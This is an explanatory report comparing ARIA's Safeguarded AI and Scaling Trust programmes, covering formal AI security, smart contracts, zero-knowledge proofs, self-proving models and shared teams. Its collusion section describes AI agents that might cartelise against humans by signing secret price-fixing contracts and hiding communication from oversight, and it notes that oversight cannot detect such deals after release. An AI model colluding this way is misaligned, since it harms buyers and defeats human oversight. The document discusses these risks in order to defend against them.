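Cryptographers often define security as a game. In one such game, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted version of one, and has to say which it is. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing. No comparable definition exists for an AI agent that has to resist persuasion. ARIA suggests researchers could limit the attacker in new ways, such as by how far ahead it can plan, how large a model it uses, or whether it can inspect the other agent's code. ARIA calls this field Formal AI Security. It also hopes for proofs of impossibility, since one such proof could save engineers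 from pursuing a whole class of designs.

Dealings between AI agents are difficult to secure because an attack on an agent can consist of ordinary, correctly signed sentences, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a misleading sentence.

The track also covers physical roots of trust, which tie digital evidence to a particular object. A signed temperature reading proves little if someone has swapped the sensor for a fake. One remedy is to check a chip's physically unclonable function, a fingerprint created by its imperfections. The owner records a new chip's responses to many electrical signals and later sends one of those signals again. A counterfeit chip would almost certainly respond differently. ARIA is also interested in tamper-resistant sensors and in watermarks written into DNA. None of these would stop someone from cooling a genuine sensor with an ice pack, so researchers also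 have to find ways to check the sensor's surroundings.

### Can coordination be separated from alignment?

ARIA argues that agents acting for people must be aligned with their users' preferences, intelligent enough for the task, and able to coordinate with others who have different aims. Scaling Trust focuses on coordination, and ARIA believes it can make progress there even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. In its first thesis, ARIA left the wider problem of alignment to others, including Safeguarded AI.

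The claim is plausible where an agreement can be enforced automatically. The buyer's agent could pay £67.50 into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money once a courier confirms delivery. The seller then doesn't need to know whether the buyer's agent is honest. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes a project in which language-model agents that did not trust each other negotiated agreements and turned them into smart contracts. Marro says that such enforcement "cannot be undermined", which is too strong because a smart contract can act only on the information it receives. This one would release the money for a wobbly desk as long as the courier confirmed delivery.

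Alignment can't replace this work either. Schmidt Sciences argues that making individual models safe is not enough when many agents with different owners interact, because groups can fail in ways that no single agent does.

However, enforcement can't correct an agent that misstates its own user's wishes. Suppose the buyer's agent enters a limit of £90 instead of £75. The midpoint between £90 and £60 is £75, so the buyer pays £7.50 more than they would have with the correct limit. The smart contract enforces this wrong agreement, and the buyer has no obvious reason to complain, since every signature is valid and the price is still within their true limit.

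A report showing which figure the agent had entered would expose this mistake. That works when the user's wish can be stated as a single number, but it is much harder to check whether an agent has understood what someone wants from a care home for their mother. Under requirement gathering, ARIA asks how to avoid losing control of agents whose goals are badly specified, but it doesn't expect to concentrate its funding there. Scaling Trust can't protect people from their own agents, though it can protect them from other people's agents without solving alignment.

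### Collusion and other risks

ARIA lists several ways the programme could do harm. Making the physical world easier for agents to verify could also make people easier to watch. Early agents might leak private information on a large scale, and if only wealthy people have access to good ones, inequality will grow. ARIA also mentions researchers who would rather build AI systems that advise people and never act for them. It replies that agents are coming anyway and need secure infrastructure, but accepts that the disagreement deserves more thought.

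Some of its planned safeguards closely match these risks. ARIA intends to ban uses that could lead to surveillance, forbid competitors from using biometric data to infer things about people, and give smaller teams computing credits and hardware. It also plans to publish most work after 60 days, with longer delays for dangerous vulnerabilities.

Scaling Trust's answer to collusion is less developed. ARIA warns that agents with cryptographic skills might "collude and cartelise against humans", and the programme's own tools could make this easier. Suppose two sellers of identical desks would each accept £60, so competition should push the price down towards that. The sellers could agree never to go below £74, but each would be tempted to undercut the other, which is one reason cartels tend to break down. If their agents could sign a secret contract that automatically fined whoever cut the price,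 the temptation would disappear and the buyer would see only two similar offers.

ARIA lists the abilities to make binding commitments and to hide communication from oversight among the advantages that AI agents have over people, but a cartel needs both abilities too. For the Arena, ARIA plans a Safety Oversight Committee to give independent opinions on matters such as challenges that might teach agents harmful skills. The committee can reject a bad challenge, but it can't detect a secret agreement between agents after their release. Schmidt Sciences is seeking research on that problem, including ways to spot collusion from partial records of what agents do and say, ideally without exposing everyone else's private dealings.

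## What the two programmes share in tools, people, teams and events

Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust remain separate programmes, but each needs methods that the other is developing. At least one organisation, the research lab Ink & Switch, takes part in both.

### Convincing someone who can't see the design

A proof is of little use to a customer or regulator who has no reason to believe it. In Safeguarded AI's May 2026 thesis, ARIA adds that outsiders need to know that a proof is about the system in front of them. It suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which would keep the design secret, and adapting confidential computing, which means running programs inside secure hardware.

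The following example is an illustration, not a joint project. A hospital buys a pump that delivers a drug into patients' veins. The manufacturer promises that the pump will never deliver more than 10 millilitres in any 60 minutes, but it won't show anyone the code. It could support the promise in three steps:

1. The manufacturer writes a model of the pump and uses Lean to prove that the code keeps to the limit in every case the model allows. Safeguarded AI is building tools for this step.
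2. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the code, a short number calculated from it that nobody can feasibly match with different code. It then gives the hospital a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden code has this fingerprint and keeps to the limit. Safeguarded AI has raised this problem, while Scaling Trust works with the cryptography that could solve it.
3. A secure chip in the pump calculates the fingerprint of the code it is running and signs the result, which the hospital compares with the published one. Scaling Trust funds tools that use secure hardware in this way.

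Without matching fingerprints, the manufacturer could prove one program correct and install another.

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built *zkPi*, a tool for part of the second step. It produces zero-knowledge proofs that Lean theorems are true. It hides the Lean proof but leaves the theorem public, so the manufacturer would also need a way to hide the code that the theorem is about. zkPi handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library within 4.5 minutes each, but only 14.1% of those in mathlib, a large library of mathematics. A proof about a real pump could be much longer than most of the proofs in these libraries.

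Secure hardware could do the second step with less computation. The manufacturer could send its code and proof to a chip that runs the proof checker and signs a statement that code with this fingerprint passed. The code would stay secret, but the hospital would have to trust the chip's design as well as the proof checker.

Even if every step works, the hospital has no proof that the pump's flow sensor is accurate. If the sensor reads too low, a patient could receive too much of the drug even though the code does what the manufacturer proved it would. The steps also don't show that 10 millilitres is a safe limit for a particular patient.

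Obadia is funding research on physical evidence that might help with the sensor. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes eleven small projects, including one at the company Living Physics on verifying remote scientific instruments. ARIA also asks whether markers printed deep inside a critical component can prove where it came from. Such markers could expose a counterfeit sensor but not a badly calibrated one.

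### Proofs about protocols

Scaling Trust needs formal proofs too, because its security reasoner has to show that each protocol is secure. ARIA wants research on generating such proofs automatically. One approach would give agents theorem provers and a large collection of precisely specified protocols, though ARIA leaves open whether AI systems need theorem provers to reason about security.

Part of the desk sale shows what such a proof could look like. The buyer's agent split its limit of 75 into 412, which it kept, and 663, which it sent. If the limit had been 90, the agent could have sent the same 663 by keeping 427. For every whole-number limit below 1,000, exactly one random number leads the agent to send 663. So if the agent is equally likely to choose any of the possible random numbers, nobody can learn anything about the limit from the number it sends alone. A theorem prover could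 check this argument for all limits at once, though a full security proof would also have to cover the later messages.

Two of Scaling Trust's first teams work on this kind of reasoning, according to ARIA. Tariq Elahi's team at the University of Edinburgh is developing a security reasoner for AI agents. Peter Gilbert's team at the RDI Foundation is developing and testing agents that audit and verify cryptographic protocols.

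Safeguarded AI could supply verified parts for such protocols. In its thesis, ARIA lists cryptographic libraries, cryptographic protocols and smart contracts among the things it might verify. Verification would help Scaling Trust because a mistake in the code can leak secrets even when the protocol's design is secure.

### Models that prove their own answers

Both theses cite *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2025), by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum. The paper proposes training a model to give each answer with a proof that a simple checker can verify. Such a proof can show a user that a particular answer is right, which the model's average accuracy in tests cannot.

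The researchers demonstrated the idea with greatest common divisors. If a user asks for the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 30, the model answers 6 and gives two more numbers, −1 and 3, as proof. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6. If the model wrongly answered 3, no two whole numbers would pass the second check, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

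For harder problems, the checker can send the model several rounds of queries, some chosen at random. It then has only a small chance of accepting a wrong answer, however the model works. Training affects how often the model can prove a correct answer, but the checker provides the protection against wrong ones.

Safeguarded AI divides the work in the same way. Self-proving models share its main limitation, which is that someone must first define a correct answer precisely enough for a program to check. That is easy for common divisors but much harder for medical advice.

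One of Scaling Trust's first two theory teams is working on self-proving models, according to ARIA. The other is investigating whether confidentiality can be part of an AI system's own design.

### From a wish to a specification

Suppose the doctor who ordered the pump had asked for "no more than 10 millilitres an hour". A programmer might apply that limit to each hour on the clock. The pump could then deliver 10 millilitres at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:01, giving the patient 20 in two minutes without breaking the rule. The wording "in any 60 minutes" prevents this but still allows the pump to deliver all 10 millilitres at once. Someone would have to think to ask the doctor about this, because only the doctor can say whether it is acceptable.

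In both programmes, ARIA wants AI to help people work out and state their requirements. Safeguarded AI's auditing tools should catch awkward cases like the one at 1:59, and ARIA also wants tools that draw out unstated requirements, including those spread across several people. In Scaling Trust, ARIA asks whether an agent can fill the gaps in its user's wishes, resolve contradictions and write the result as a formal policy. One challenge under consideration for the Arena would test how few rounds of questions an agent needs to do this.

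The settings differ, though. A specification for a power grid may affect millions of people for years, so the people writing it have to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. ARIA funds six Safeguarded AI teams, with backgrounds including law, economics and philosophy, to connect specifications and verification with society's values. An agent buying a desk serves one person and may need a policy within seconds. Public deliberation would be far too slow for that, but a tool that finds gaps in a draft specification or policy could help both programmes.

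### People in common

Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco wrote the Scaling Trust thesis. In the February 2026 version, they thank Safeguarded AI's leaders, Dalrymple and Ammann, for their contributions, as well as Paradise, one of the researchers behind self-proving models. Dalrymple and Ammann were therefore contributing ideas to Scaling Trust about six months before ARIA put the two programmes in one space.

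Dalrymple and Greco have also both worked on projects connected to Filecoin, a cryptocurrency paid to people who store other people's files. Dalrymple co-invented it, and Greco, Scaling Trust's external technical advisor, led cryptography research at Protocol Labs, the company behind it. According to ARIA, Greco's team there pioneered the use of zero-knowledge cryptography in working systems. Their shared background may help explain why proofs and cryptography appear in both programmes, but it isn't evidence that the two work together at ARIA.

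### Ink & Switch, in both programmes

In October, *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) introduced a research centre with £2.4m from Scaling Trust. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, is setting it up with the non-profit SINE Foundation, the startup Light Squares and Ink & Switch. By then, Safeguarded AI had been funding Ink & Switch's work for a year.

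That earlier work is GAIOS, which Ink & Switch presents in *Introducing GAIOS* as its contribution to Safeguarded AI. Ink & Switch also maintains Automerge, software that lets people edit separate copies of a document and merges their changes automatically. One goal of Safeguarded AI is similar software for AI agents working on proofs, but proofs are harder to merge than text.

For example, suppose the water tank's certificate has a ceiling of 10 metres and its model allows inflows of up to 1. One agent lowers the ceiling to 5, which is valid because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. A second agent, working on another copy, raises the largest allowed inflow to 2, which is also valid because 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. The two edits are to different lines, so ordinary software would merge them without reporting a conflict. But the merged certificate is false, because 0.8 × 5 + 2 = 6, which is above the ceiling of 5.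 The database ARIA wants would check the proof again when merging and identify the condition that failed.

In *collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding ai*, on the funding platform Manifund, Ink & Switch acknowledged that Safeguarded AI would probably not achieve all its goals, but expected to produce useful open-source software anyway. That is reasonable, because people can use the tools to collaborate on ordinary documents as well as proofs.

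CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* sets out the hypothesis that agents with cryptographic proofs can reach agreements that people, or agents without such proofs, would not. Kleppmann gives the example of a steelmaker that wants to prove its steel is low-carbon. Testing the metal might reveal how the company made it, but not the carbon emissions from producing the electricity and hydrogen the company used.

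The company could instead prove that a list of payments came from its bank, then match each payment to a digital invoice. The records might show that it bought green hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke, the coal-based fuel used in blast furnaces. A zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing the records. The company would also have to prove that it wasn't reselling another producer's steel.

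Kleppmann calls the result compelling evidence, which is fair as long as the records are complete. Proving that the company did not buy coke is the hardest part, because it could have used another bank account or a subsidiary. The method is closer to an audit than to Safeguarded AI's proofs, but it might supply evidence for the assumptions about the physical world that those proofs rely on.

### Similar subjects, different teams

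Ink & Switch works in both programmes, but none of the people ARIA lists as leading Safeguarded AI's 22 theory projects also leads one of Scaling Trust's seven named tooling projects. ARIA's programme pages describe Safeguarded AI's eight cybersecurity projects and Scaling Trust's two theory teams by subject, not by name, so there could be more overlap among them.

None of the leaders of the 22 projects ran a Scaling Trust discovery project either. The 14 discovery projects were short studies between December 2025 and February 2026, each with up to £20,000 in funding. Three discovery project leaders now run larger Scaling Trust projects: Kleppmann, Davide Crapis and Samuele Marro. Marro's project, Dovetail, automates the design of protocols for agents.

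Several projects in the two programmes do have similar subjects.

| Subject | Safeguarded AI | Scaling Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Communication protocols | Nobuko Yoshida, Oxford | Kiran Gopinathan, Basis AI |
| Diagrams as mathematics | Fabio Zanasi, University College London | Martti Karvonen, University College London |
| Supply chains | HASH, a startup | Martin Kleppmann, Cambridge |
| AI acting in the world | Alessandro Abate, Oxford | Amanda Prorok, Cambridge |

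Yoshida's project was about specifying protocols for independent processes whose behaviour involves chance. Gopinathan's discovery project was about formally verified coordination between agents, for which Basis has a language called Pact. Precise rules for communication could, for example, forbid a seller's agent from requesting payment before the buyer's agent has accepted a price. Software could then check whether an agent's code ever breaks the rule. Separate teams ran the two projects, both of which have closed.

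Zanasi and Karvonen work at the same university and use diagrams in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. Zanasi studied processes that involve chance, while Karvonen used such diagrams to study cryptographic trust.

The supply-chain projects could complement each other. HASH models how medicines reach patients, to help companies cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. The accuracy of its models depends on the data that companies supply, and Kleppmann's discovery project examined ways to make supply-chain data verifiable.

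The last two projects have less in common. Abate's team works on formally certifying AI agents. Prorok's team hides watermarks in robots' movements, which could help an observer check which control program a robot is using, though that program might still be unsafe.

### Events and funding calls

The October 2025 workshop helped shape Scaling Trust, and ARIA has published recordings of its 13 speakers. Five were from ARIA, but neither Dalrymple nor Ammann spoke, nor did anyone leading a Safeguarded AI theory project. Topics included cryptography, robots and quantum data. Jessica Man, a doctoral student of Kleppmann's, spoke about using cryptography to verify sustainability claims. She and Kleppmann had already shown how a data centre could prove to each customer the carbon emissions from that customer's computing, counting only emissions from electricity. CCTI extends that work.

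ARIA later held a demo day for the discovery teams. It also expects the people it funds to spend time together at workshops and whole-programme events. These events bring together teams within a programme, but they don't guarantee that a proof engineer in Safeguarded AI will meet a cryptographer in Scaling Trust.

The two programmes have also kept separate funding calls since the merger. Innovate UK Business Connect, which publicises funding opportunities, listed a deadline of 31 October 2026 for both calls. Its *ARIA* notice for the cybersecurity call also listed decisions as due by 30 November. Scaling Trust's call offers between £100,000 and £3m for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. A team that wanted to build the whole hospital pump example would have to fit it into one of these calls or divide the work between them.
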